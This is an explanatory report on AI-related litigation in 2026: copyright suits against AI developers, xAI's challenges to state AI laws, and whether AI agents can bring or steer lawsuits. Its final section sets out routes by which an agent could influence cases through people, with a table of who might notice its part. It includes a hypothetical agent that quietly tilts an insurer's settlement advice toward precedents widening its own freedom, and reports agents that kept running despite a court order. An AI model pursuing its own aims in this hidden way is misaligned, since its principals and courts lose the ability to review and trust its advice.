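Two other appeals courts have ruled on a related statute, which forbids people to remove "copyright management information" from copies of a work. This information includes the author's name and the licence terms. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers complained that the coding assistants Copilot and Codex sometimes reproduced their code without it. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the AI developers on 16 September 2026. Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026) explains that the judges held that generating new text that never contained the information does not count as removing it from a copy.

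On 4 December the Second Circuit revived a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The sites say OpenAI removed copyright management information from their articles before training on them. According to Weld (2026), in *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, the court accepted that this harm resembles traditional copyright infringement.

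The two decisions don't clearly conflict, since the programmers objected to what the models wrote and the news sites objected to how OpenAI prepared its training data. Neither settles whether training is lawful. *GitHub* is still binding precedent in favor of AI developers in the circuit where most of them are based, on a question that attracted far less attention than fair use.

### The OpenAI litigation in New York

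The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, though OpenAI had wanted them in northern California.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on whether the training was fair use. No decision had been reported by 5 December. A judge grants summary judgment only if the important facts are undisputed, so Stein could leave some or all of the question to a jury.

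Much of the argument concerns market harm, and the news organisations have evidence from inside the companies, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that OpenAI's products are "largely substitutive" and an existential threat to publishers. Microsoft found that click-through rates to the Times and the Daily News were 83–93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine. Some of the lawyers Digiday interviewed thought this evidence destroyed the fair-use defence, while others thought it was damaging but not decisive.

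These figures are weaker evidence if Stein considers the training copies separately from what the chatbot does later. Readers stop clicking because the chatbot answers their questions, often using web pages it has just looked up. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, makes the same distinction. It told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't.

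Stein has to follow the Second Circuit's decisions on Google's book search, which helps the developers, and on Texaco's photocopying, which helps the copyright holders. In its brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026) tries to distinguish the Google decision and argues that the Supreme Court's Warhol decision has significantly undermined the developers' other authorities. It also argues that the developers are wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

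### The Justice Department's statement of interest

On 1 September 2026, days before the motions, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, explains that a statement of interest is the government's equivalent of an amicus brief but needs no permission from the court. The government files such statements sparingly, and the judge can ignore them. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* says this one appears to be the government's first direct intervention in the suits over training.

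The Department asked the court to judge training separately from any infringing text a model later produces. It called training highly transformative because the developer copies articles to build a model that learns statistical patterns, not to let people read them. It rejected market dilution, arguing that copyright protects an author's expression but doesn't protect the author's sales from competition. It also warned that requiring licences for training would harm innovation and national security. The Copyright Office had taken the opposite view of dilution in a May 2025 report, so Stein faces a disagreement between two federal bodies on one of the main points.

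Sag agrees with most of the statement and has made similar arguments since 2009. He also objects that licensing deals with large publishers cover only a tiny fraction of the text that a leading model needs. But in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026), a Times spokesperson says that the administration is siding with trillion-dollar companies against the creators whose work those companies stole.

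Other defendants also used the statement. ROSS sent it to the Third Circuit within days, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States’ Statement of Interest* (2026). Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support ROSS's defence, and the judges agreed.

### Fifty-six friends of the court

On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, nearly as many as the Supreme Court received in *Heller*, although the trial court's ruling will bind no other court. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists publishers, record companies, screenwriters and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the plaintiffs' side. Library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, technology trade groups and the image and video companies Midjourney and Runway support OpenAI and Microsoft.

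OpenAI has also used the briefs outside court. On 30 October it published excerpts from 20 of them under the title "Fair use benefits everyone" and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company left out Wikimedia's brief and every brief for the news organisations. OpenAI did quote Sag, whose brief Hendrix counts as supporting neither party.

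### Europe

Courts in Europe have given different answers, partly because they faced different questions. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty dropped its claim about training during the London trial because it couldn't show that any training had happened in Britain. The High Court then held in November 2025 that an image model is not itself an infringing copy, because it doesn't store the pictures. A week later a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a suit by the German society that licenses music for songwriters. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that this was a form of copying that the EU's exception for text and data mining didn't excuse. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025 how that exception and the rights of press publishers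 apply to a chatbot, and the answer will matter much more than the Munich ruling.

### Test cases or ordinary defence?

Most of what the developers have done in court needs no strategic explanation. Rijo reports that the publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. At the minimum of $750 per work, the damages would be $8.1 billion, and any defendant facing such a bill would plead fair use, whether or not it expected to be sued again. OpenAI also uses narrower defenses when it finds them. *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims* (Clough, 2026) describes how the company invoked a recent Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, against one claim by four news companies. That argument could shrink the case without helping to establish that training is fair use.

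In India, OpenAI seems more interested in the rule. The news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its reports. In July 2026 the court refused for the time being and found provisionally that the training was a permitted use for research. But it also held that Indian courts can hear such a claim even if the training took place on servers abroad. Mint's *Can Indian publishers sue OpenAI over ChatGPT training?* (2026) reports that OpenAI challenged this finding in November. Like the officials in *Camreta*, OpenAI had won the immediate dispute and objected to a rule that others could use against it. It also had an ordinary reason to object, because ANI's suit continues and would be much weaker if the objection succeeded. OpenAI raised a similar objection in Canada and lost, as Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) recounts.

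Thomson Reuters looks more like a strategic litigant than any of the developers do. It had already won in the trial court, and its opponent no longer had a business. Yet Montgomery-Reeves writes that Bibas sent the case to the Third Circuit early "at the parties' request". An early appeal can save both sides the cost of a pointless trial, so the request doesn't prove a strategic motive, but the damages from a defunct startup can't have justified six years of litigation on their own. The binding precedent on headnotes is valuable to Thomson Reuters against every future competitor.

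Thomson Reuters also argued as though it wanted a narrow ruling. Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* quotes the line "This is not a generative AI case" from its brief. A narrow argument was easier to win, and a broad rule against training might have hurt Thomson Reuters later, because it trains AI products of its own. ROSS tried to broaden the case. Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* describes ROSS invoking national security and the principle that no one can own the law.

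The organisations that filed the 56 briefs have the clearest interest in precedent. Midjourney would benefit greatly from a ruling that training is fair use, even though it gains nothing if OpenAI avoids paying the Times. The record companies would benefit from the opposite ruling. OpenAI's public post suggests that it cares about precedent too, since a company concerned only with what it might owe the Times would have little reason to tell the public that fair use benefits everyone. But OpenAI might just be protecting its reputation after months of embarrassing quotations from its staff.

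So far, the developers look like repeat players defending themselves in the copyright suits, while their suits against state AI laws are much closer to planned campaigns. Developers could still influence which court gives the first binding answer on generative AI. Whoever loses before Stein can appeal to the Second Circuit, but if OpenAI loses, it can instead try to settle, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*. That would be harder this time, because the Times and the Authors Guild care about the legal rule as well as the money, and a deal with one plaintiff wouldn't end the others' suits. Each new licence for future training also gives later plaintiffs more evidence on the fourth fair use factor. David Buttle, who runs a coalition of publishers, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and four other companies had already signed such deals, which he said proves the content has a market price.

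## What have AI developers gained by suing to block laws that regulate them?

Unlike the defendants in the copyright suits, a company that sues to block a law can choose which law to challenge, in which court and when. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done this three times, suing California in December 2025, Colorado in April 2026 and Minnesota in July 2026. The company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, makes the Grok chatbot and the Grok Imagine image generator.

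Musk's companies had brought such suits before. X Corp., which runs the social network X, challenged a 2024 California law on political deepfakes, and a judge blocked the law. In 2025 X Corp. sued to overturn a similar law in Minnesota. The company said no other social media platform was challenging the Minnesota law, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk's X sues to overturn Minnesota political deepfakes ban*.

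A plaintiff suing to block a law usually begins by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing the law until the case is over. The judge considers whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether it would meanwhile suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair, and how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would do to the state and the public. A plaintiff can fail on any of these points, so the judge may refuse the injunction for reasons unrelated to whether the law is constitutional.

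### California: a summary of the training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* lists what the summary must cover, including the sources of the data, its intellectual property status, and any personal information or synthetic data in it. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

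xAI made three arguments. It said that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and that a state which forces a company to publish a secret destroys the company's property. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's claim that such secrets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also called the law too vague to follow. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* gives the company's example, which is that a developer can't tell whether it may simply name "the Internet" as a source. Finally, xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

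In March 2026 a federal trial judge refused xAI's request for an injunction against AB 2013. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025) reports that xAI hadn't shown that the law would reach any trade secrets. On the speech claim, according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*, the judge used a test for commercial speech such as advertising. A rule passes if it advances a substantial public interest without an excessive burden, and the judge thought AB 2013 probably would.

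xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The appeal went badly at the hearing on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, describes a sceptical panel whose members cited the circuit's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November.

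California's supporters compare the summary to a list of ingredients. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point out that AB 2013 doesn't require anyone to reveal source code or model weights. They add that researchers could find child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because they could look inside it. (Rashkovich works for a group that filed an amicus brief for California.) xAI can answer that food labels don't name the suppliers, and that AI developers compete partly by finding better data. The strength of both arguments depends on how much detail the law requires. Popular AI explains that an illustrator who suspects Grok of training on her drawings might learn the name of a dataset and the dates of collection, but the law doesn't expressly entitle her to a searchable list of works. Such a general summary would reveal few secrets,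 but it would also give the public less information than California's supporters suggest.

### Colorado: a law that changed before any ruling

Colorado's SB 24-205 required much more of developers. According to *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026), the law covered companies that made or used "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. These companies had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", assess the systems' effects and disclose information about them. The state attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation.

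xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. It argued that the law would force it to change Grok's training and answers to suit Colorado's opinions, in violation of the First Amendment. It also said that the law regulated work done entirely outside Colorado, left its main terms undefined, and denied equal protection by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

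No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. On 24 April xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the court to suspend the case because the legislature might soon replace the law. A magistrate judge agreed three days later. His order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, forbids Weiser to enforce SB 24-205, or any law that replaced it in that legislative session, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.

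Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), the new law requires a company to tell people before it uses an automated system in an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, keep records for three years, and in some cases offer corrections and human review.

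Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) attributes this retreat to xAI's suit and the Justice Department's intervention. The dates suggest a smaller role for both, because a working group convened by Polis had published its own proposal on 17 March, 23 days before xAI sued. According to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), that proposal already narrowed the law and moved its start to 1 January 2027, as the legislature later did. Weiser and four other leading Colorado Democrats had also raised concerns about the original law and won a delay in 2025. xAI quoted them approvingly in its complaint, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026).

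Still, Colorado's lawmakers had failed to agree on a reform in two regular sessions and a special one. After the suit, they introduced a bill on 1 May and passed it within eight days, by 57–6 and 34–1. Their session was about to end and the old law was about to take effect, so they might have hurried anyway. The National Law Review attributes the reform effort partly to pressure that the Trump administration had begun applying months before xAI sued. The suit may have helped the bill pass, but the working group had already settled much of its content.

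The suit's clearest effect is on enforcement. The April order also covers the new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October. If Colorado adopted the final rules in mid-December, xAI would have until mid-January to file its request, and the court would then need time to decide. Violations before that decision would go unpunished. Nothing in the order limits this protection to xAI, so every other company covered by the law benefits too.

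Colorado's repeal and replacement of its AI law may also make some or all of xAI's claims moot, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC. In *Heller*, Levy and his colleagues lobbied Congress to prevent a repeal from mooting their case, because they wanted the precedent. xAI agreed to put its case on hold while the legislature considered replacing the law. It seems to want relief from the law more than a ruling, although it kept the right to amend its complaint and challenge the new law.

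### The Justice Department's task force

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. The memo that created it a month later said its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department was to review the states' laws and refer the most burdensome ones to the task force.

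The task force cannot cancel a law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Congress expressly barred the states from regulating airline prices and routes but has passed no such statute for AI. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a law is invalid for some other reason. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the memo proposed arguing that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations.

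In Colorado the Department instead relied on equal protection. It argued that a company told to prevent unequal results will adjust its system by race and sex until the results are equal, which is itself discrimination. Colorado hasn't had to answer this argument in court. The statute's defenders could point out that it covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, according to the definition quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. An employer can check whether its hiring test unfairly excludes women without setting a quota.

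xAI's equal-protection claim also allowed the Department to join the case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, written to help black Americans enforce their rights, gives the federal government a right to join equal-protection suits of general public importance. Weiser had said in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that the President has no free-standing authority to challenge state AI laws unless Congress acts. Congress had acted here by passing the 1964 statute, and Weiser's office didn't oppose the Department's motion. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the intervention the administration's first move in court against state regulation of AI.

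In August 2026 the Department also supported xAI in Minnesota by filing a statement of interest, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This help matters because xAI's opponent is also a repeat player, and xAI can't pay it to settle.

### Minnesota: a ban on "nudification" tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users use software to turn an ordinary photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic nude. Victims can sue for damages, and companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the state Senate passed the bill unanimously and that only one House member didn't support it.

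The governor signed the law in May, and it was due to take effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for emergency relief two days later, arguing that the law bans speech because of its content and covers far too much speech. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect, reasoning that xAI would not have waited nearly three months to sue if it were in much danger. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he again relied mainly on the delay, found no irreparable harm, and didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

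xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, blocked the law until it decides the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* describes the law as on hold, although xAI had asked Judge Frank only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI.

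Minnesota defended its ban by telling the appeals court that products like Grok Imagine generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. The state already punishes people who share intimate pictures without consent, but such laws apply only after someone has shared a picture, and the person responsible may be anonymous. Banning the tool could prevent the picture from being made. xAI replied that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images, and it has begun suing users who it says evade them.

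Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues against Minnesota's law, though its author plainly dislikes Musk. HF 1606 isn't limited to images made without consent, so it could apply to someone who edits a photo of herself. The state's supreme court had earlier upheld a ban on sharing intimate pictures and explained which limits saved it, but the legislature didn't use those limits as a guide. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one. In California, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, is supporting the state against xAI. Free-speech groups therefore don't uniformly accept or reject xAI's argument, and the Minnesota law looks harder to defend than California's.

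### Why the speech argument matters most

If a court held that a model's design or output is protected speech, every law that affects what models produce would become harder to defend. States could respond to narrower rulings by amending the law in question. If a court struck down AB 2013 as too vague, California could define its terms and pass it again, and if the court found that the law took trade secrets, the state could exempt them. Colorado could have resolved the equal-protection claim by deleting the exemption for diversity.

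How hard a law is to defend depends on the standard of review, the test that a court applies to it. Under rational-basis review, the state needs only a sensible reason for the law, and it nearly always wins. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state has to show that the law advances an important interest without burdening speech much more than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it, and few laws survive. Changing the test can affect many laws that nobody has challenged yet, as with the end of *Chevron*.

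xAI asks for strict scrutiny, and its main authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media platforms remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court explained that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. xAI argues that it makes similar choices when it selects training data, fine-tunes Grok and writes the standing instructions that Grok follows. A state that makes it change those choices to get fairer answers would then be changing its message. xAI also cites *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the website designer's case from 2023, in which the Court held that Colorado couldn't compel her to create a message she disagreed with. And it argues that users have a right of their own to receive Grok's answers, which would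 matter even if a machine can't speak.

*Moody* is a weaker authority than this suggests. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the two laws covered, so three justices dismissed the passages about expression as dicta. The majority also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that merely respond to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that if a platform's owners use an algorithm to carry out their own decision about which posts to remove, the decision is still theirs. She was less sure that anybody with First Amendment rights has made a choice if the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out what is hateful.

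Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, faced a similar question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, and she sued the company that made it. The company asked Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games and other protected media, but hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are expression. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech.

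In *Garcia*, Conway decided only that the company hadn't yet shown that AI output is speech, though her ruling is often taken to mean that it isn't. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

Both sides can use Grok's history. According to KUNC, xAI publicised an update in July 2025 instructing Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Soon afterwards Grok praised Hitler, and xAI briefly took it offline. The instruction supports xAI's claim that it gives Grok a point of view, as an owner might give a newspaper one. But if nobody at xAI meant Grok to praise Hitler, it is hard to call those replies the company's message. A developer that claims a model's output as its speech may also find it harder to deny responsibility when that output defames or injures somebody.

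The three state laws raise the question in different ways. California's AB 2013 requires xAI to describe its product but doesn't regulate what Grok produces. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains that under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer*, the government may generally require "purely factual" and uncontroversial disclosures under the easier test. xAI replies that the law singles out a particular subject and so needs stricter review. Minnesota's law concerns the output itself, and pictures, even offensive ones, have long counted as expression. Colorado had the best reply to the speech argument, because its law covered decisions about people. A bank's refusal of a loan isn't protected speech just because a model calculated the score. xAI counters that the law also bound developers, who would have to redesign or retrain the one model that everyone uses, including for conversations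 unrelated to loans.

### Results so far

By early December 2026, xAI had no precedent and no ruling that any of the three laws was unconstitutional, but it had obtained practical relief in two states. Colorado's original duties never took effect, and Minnesota could enforce its ban for two months before the Eighth Circuit stopped it. California has been able to enforce AB 2013 from the start.

xAI paid $405 to file the Colorado suit. Its lawyers will have cost far more, but the penalties it faces are large enough to make even an unlikely victory worth pursuing. Twenty violations of the Minnesota law could cost $10 million. Techdirt reports that xAI had told the court it would have to restrict Grok's image editing if the law took effect. An injunction removes that risk for as long as it lasts, even if the state eventually wins.

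Delay therefore harms states even when their laws are valid. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Rashkovich warns that if developers keep asking for injunctions, laws will start and stop unpredictably while AI systems become more capable. After a year's delay, a law could take effect when the models it was written for have already been replaced. But delay also protects a company if the law turns out to be unconstitutional, because a trade secret can't be made secret again once it is published, and a company usually can't recover its compliance costs from the state.

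The suits seem less carefully chosen as test cases than *Heller*. Levy's team looked for the harshest gun law in the country. In California, xAI challenged a mild law in a circuit with recent decisions against its position. The Minnesota law is a better target, but xAI sued so late that the trial judge never reached the speech question. xAI is also an unsympathetic plaintiff there, because the state accuses its product of generating abuse images. A strategic litigant might have found a small photo-editing firm to be the plaintiff and sued in May. xAI may simply be fighting the laws that bother it most.

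The choice of cases affects other people too. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) argues that courts already regulate AI when they decide private lawsuits, and that they may generalise badly from the unusual facts and narrow range of parties before them. The paper is about suits against developers, but the concern also applies to suits that developers bring. Some of the first appellate decisions on AI and free speech may depend on the facts of one company and its chatbot.

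The California appeal carries the largest risk for other developers. Transformer reports that a broad victory for xAI could endanger the transparency rules that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 set for the most advanced models. Even a loss could help developers a little if the Ninth Circuit keeps the intermediate test, because they could demand evidence for each new disclosure rule. California wants the court to apply rational-basis review instead. If the court does so in a published opinion, SB 53 will be easier to defend, and xAI would have done better to accept the March ruling, which set no binding precedent.

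## Could an AI agent bring or steer a lawsuit today?

xAI was able to sue three states because a corporation has the capacity to sue, which means that courts accept it as a party in its own name. Its chatbot Grok has no such capacity, and nor does any other AI system in the United States. But an agent can do much of the work behind a lawsuit that somebody else files.

In November 2026 Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, sued Meta for $75,000 with the help of Meta's own Muse agent. Koebler (2026) reports in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* that Thomas had given the agent access to his business's Facebook pages, and Meta's filters mistook it for a hacker and disabled the accounts. Thomas says that he did nothing in the case and that the agent "filed the whole lawsuit herself". The agent also faxed the White House, complained to two federal agencies and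 contacted Senator Tim Scott, whose office listed the agent as someone to keep informed. Thomas says in IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000* that the agent sent more than 100 messages in total, and that he would once have thought a lawsuit too complicated or expensive.

Koebler got a copy of the complaint from the court, so the suit is real, but only Thomas's word supports the claim that the agent ran it alone. The suit is possible because Thomas is a person and the lost business was his.

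### Why an agent can't sue in its own name

In early 2026 somebody filed a claim in Orange County, North Carolina, that named an AI agent as the plaintiff. Kenh14, a Vietnamese news site, reports that the agent came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and that the claim sought $100 from a human for unpaid work and poor treatment on a joint project. A human acted as the agent's "next friend", the role in which an adult can sue for a child. But a next friend only helps a person who has legal rights and can't conduct a case alone, and under current American law an AI system has no rights to enforce. Press coverage seems to have stopped at the filing, so the outcome is unclear, though dismissal is by far the most likely.

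The person who filed the suit may not have cared whether it succeeded. Traders had bet $663,000 on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February, and the terms in Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* counted any filing, even one that a court later threw out. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?*, a report on a cryptocurrency news site, mentions traders' worry that someone could file a meritless suit just to settle the bet. Nothing shows that this happened, but the possibility makes the case poor evidence that an agent decided to sue.

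Legislatures could change this. In a 2004 case about whales and dolphins, the Ninth Circuit found nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from letting animals sue, but Congress hadn't done so in the statutes at issue. The same reasoning could apply to software. But Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

Even a plaintiff with capacity needs standing, which requires an injury of its own. In March 2026 Seth Brunell asked Vermont Superior Court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from changing its software, because he believed the change would destroy four "entities" he had found in it. The judge refused the order in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026). A litigant generally can't assert someone else's rights, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the entities were autonomous, had rights that overrode OpenAI's control of its product, or could appoint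 Brunell to represent them, all of which Brunell had assumed. The judge left Brunell's own claims for a later hearing.

Standing requirements limit humans too. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* summarises a 2025 ruling against a man who argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake in OpenAI's conduct. The court required a concrete injury. An agent that hoped to test a rule in court would therefore need to find someone the rule had hurt, much as the *Loper Bright* lawyers sought out herring fishermen.

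Lawyer licensing is a further obstacle. People may represent themselves, but they normally need a licence to represent anyone else, and no state licenses software. As early as 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because the person who signed it for the plaintiff had no licence. Unlike people, companies can't represent themselves. Mealey's reported in *Judge Tosses Perplexity Trademark Suit After Plaintiff Fails To Secure Counsel* (2025) that a California federal judge dismissed a data company's suit because the company ignored repeated warnings to hire a lawyer.

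### Working through other people

An agent can still influence a case through people and organisations that are allowed to sue or file briefs. A human always signs what is filed, but who might notice the agent's part varies greatly.

| Route | Who must sign | Who could notice the agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting for a person without a lawyer | That person | The judge and the opponent, from the text; the AI developer, from its records |
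| Drafting for a lawyer | The lawyer | The lawyer; the judge, if the draft contains errors |
| Advising which cases to bring, settle or appeal | Nobody signs the advice; the client approves a settlement and a lawyer signs any filing | The client and its lawyers |
| Acting through a company | A licensed lawyer, on the instructions of someone with authority in the company | The company's managers and the lawyer |
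| Paying for other people's suits | Someone with authority over the money signs the funding contract; the plaintiff's lawyer signs the filings | The plaintiff and the lawyer; the court, if it requires disclosure |
| Writing amicus briefs | Usually a lawyer, for a named person or organisation | The lawyer and the organisation |

Whoever signs a filing in federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the facts have support and that the legal argument rests on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A judge can fine a signer who didn't check. Courts also seem unwilling to let people avoid responsibility for what their AI agents do. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, describes a dispute in which the marketing agency Capconvert got an order barring a former employee, Benjamin Brown, from using its information or AI tools built with that information. His agents kept running.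 Brown tried to distinguish his own conduct from theirs, but in July 2026 a magistrate judge disagreed and found that he had violated the order.

Judges notice AI drafting mostly when it is bad. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Arizona received a complaint that cited many statutes but alleged no facts, concluded that ChatGPT had apparently written it, and told the plaintiff to write the next version himself. 404 Media's *Lawyer for Guy Who Sued Women Who Called Him ‘Psycho’* describes a licensed attorney whose filings cited cases that don't exist. A competent draft has no such marks, so these examples are little help in estimating how often AI drafting goes unnoticed.

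Advice about which cases to pursue leaves even less of a trace, and for anyone trying to change the law it matters more than drafting. Suppose an insurer asks an agent which of 400 claims to settle. The agent recommends paying the claimants with strong facts and fighting the rest. The insurer's staff see 400 sensible recommendations, and the courts see only the weak claims. If the agent gave some weight to a precedent that would widen its own freedom of action, a reviewer would have to compare the whole set of recommendations with the insurer's interests to detect it. (Whether an agent would have any reason to do this is a separate matter.)

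An opponent might obtain the conversations in which an agent gave such advice, but the law on this is unsettled. Law360 describes a February 2026 ruling by Judge Jed Rakoff that a fraud defendant's queries to Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, because Claude was not his attorney. Two magistrate judges instead protected the AI-assisted work of plaintiffs who represented themselves, and one of them reasoned that chatbots are "tools, not persons".

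Controlling a company might seem to give an agent the most independence. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already lets someone set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it through its operating agreement, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. The company would have capacity to sue even though the software doesn't. Other scholars doubt that such a company could last, and it would still need a lawyer willing to take instructions from software.

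Money can be harder to trace. The billionaire Peter Thiel secretly paid for the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against the news site Gawker, and the public found out only after a jury awarded Hogan $140 million in 2016. An agent with access to its principal's funds could also support suits secretly, and the plaintiffs might know only the name of the fund. Amicus briefs cost far less than lawsuits, and agents could make them cheaper still. But a side with many briefs seems to gain little from one more, so filing large numbers of them might only give clerks more to read.

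### How well do people with AI and no lawyer do?

The best evidence on what AI can do in court comes from people who represent themselves. A working paper by Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California covers more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases from fiscal 2005 to 2026. Thubron reports in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* that the self-represented share rose from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. By 2025, these cases generated more than two and a half times as many docket entries per court in their first 180 days as they had before AI.

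Shah and Levy also sampled 1,600 complaints filed since 2019 and flagged more than 18% of those from 2026 as probably containing AI-generated text. If the number of other lawsuits had stayed constant, the rise to 16.8% would mean about 60% more self-represented cases, so nearly two in five self-represented cases would be additional. The flagged complaints are too few to account for all of these additional cases. The detection method may miss a lot of AI text, and some people may ask a chatbot for advice and then write the complaint themselves. Something other than AI may also be bringing people to court.

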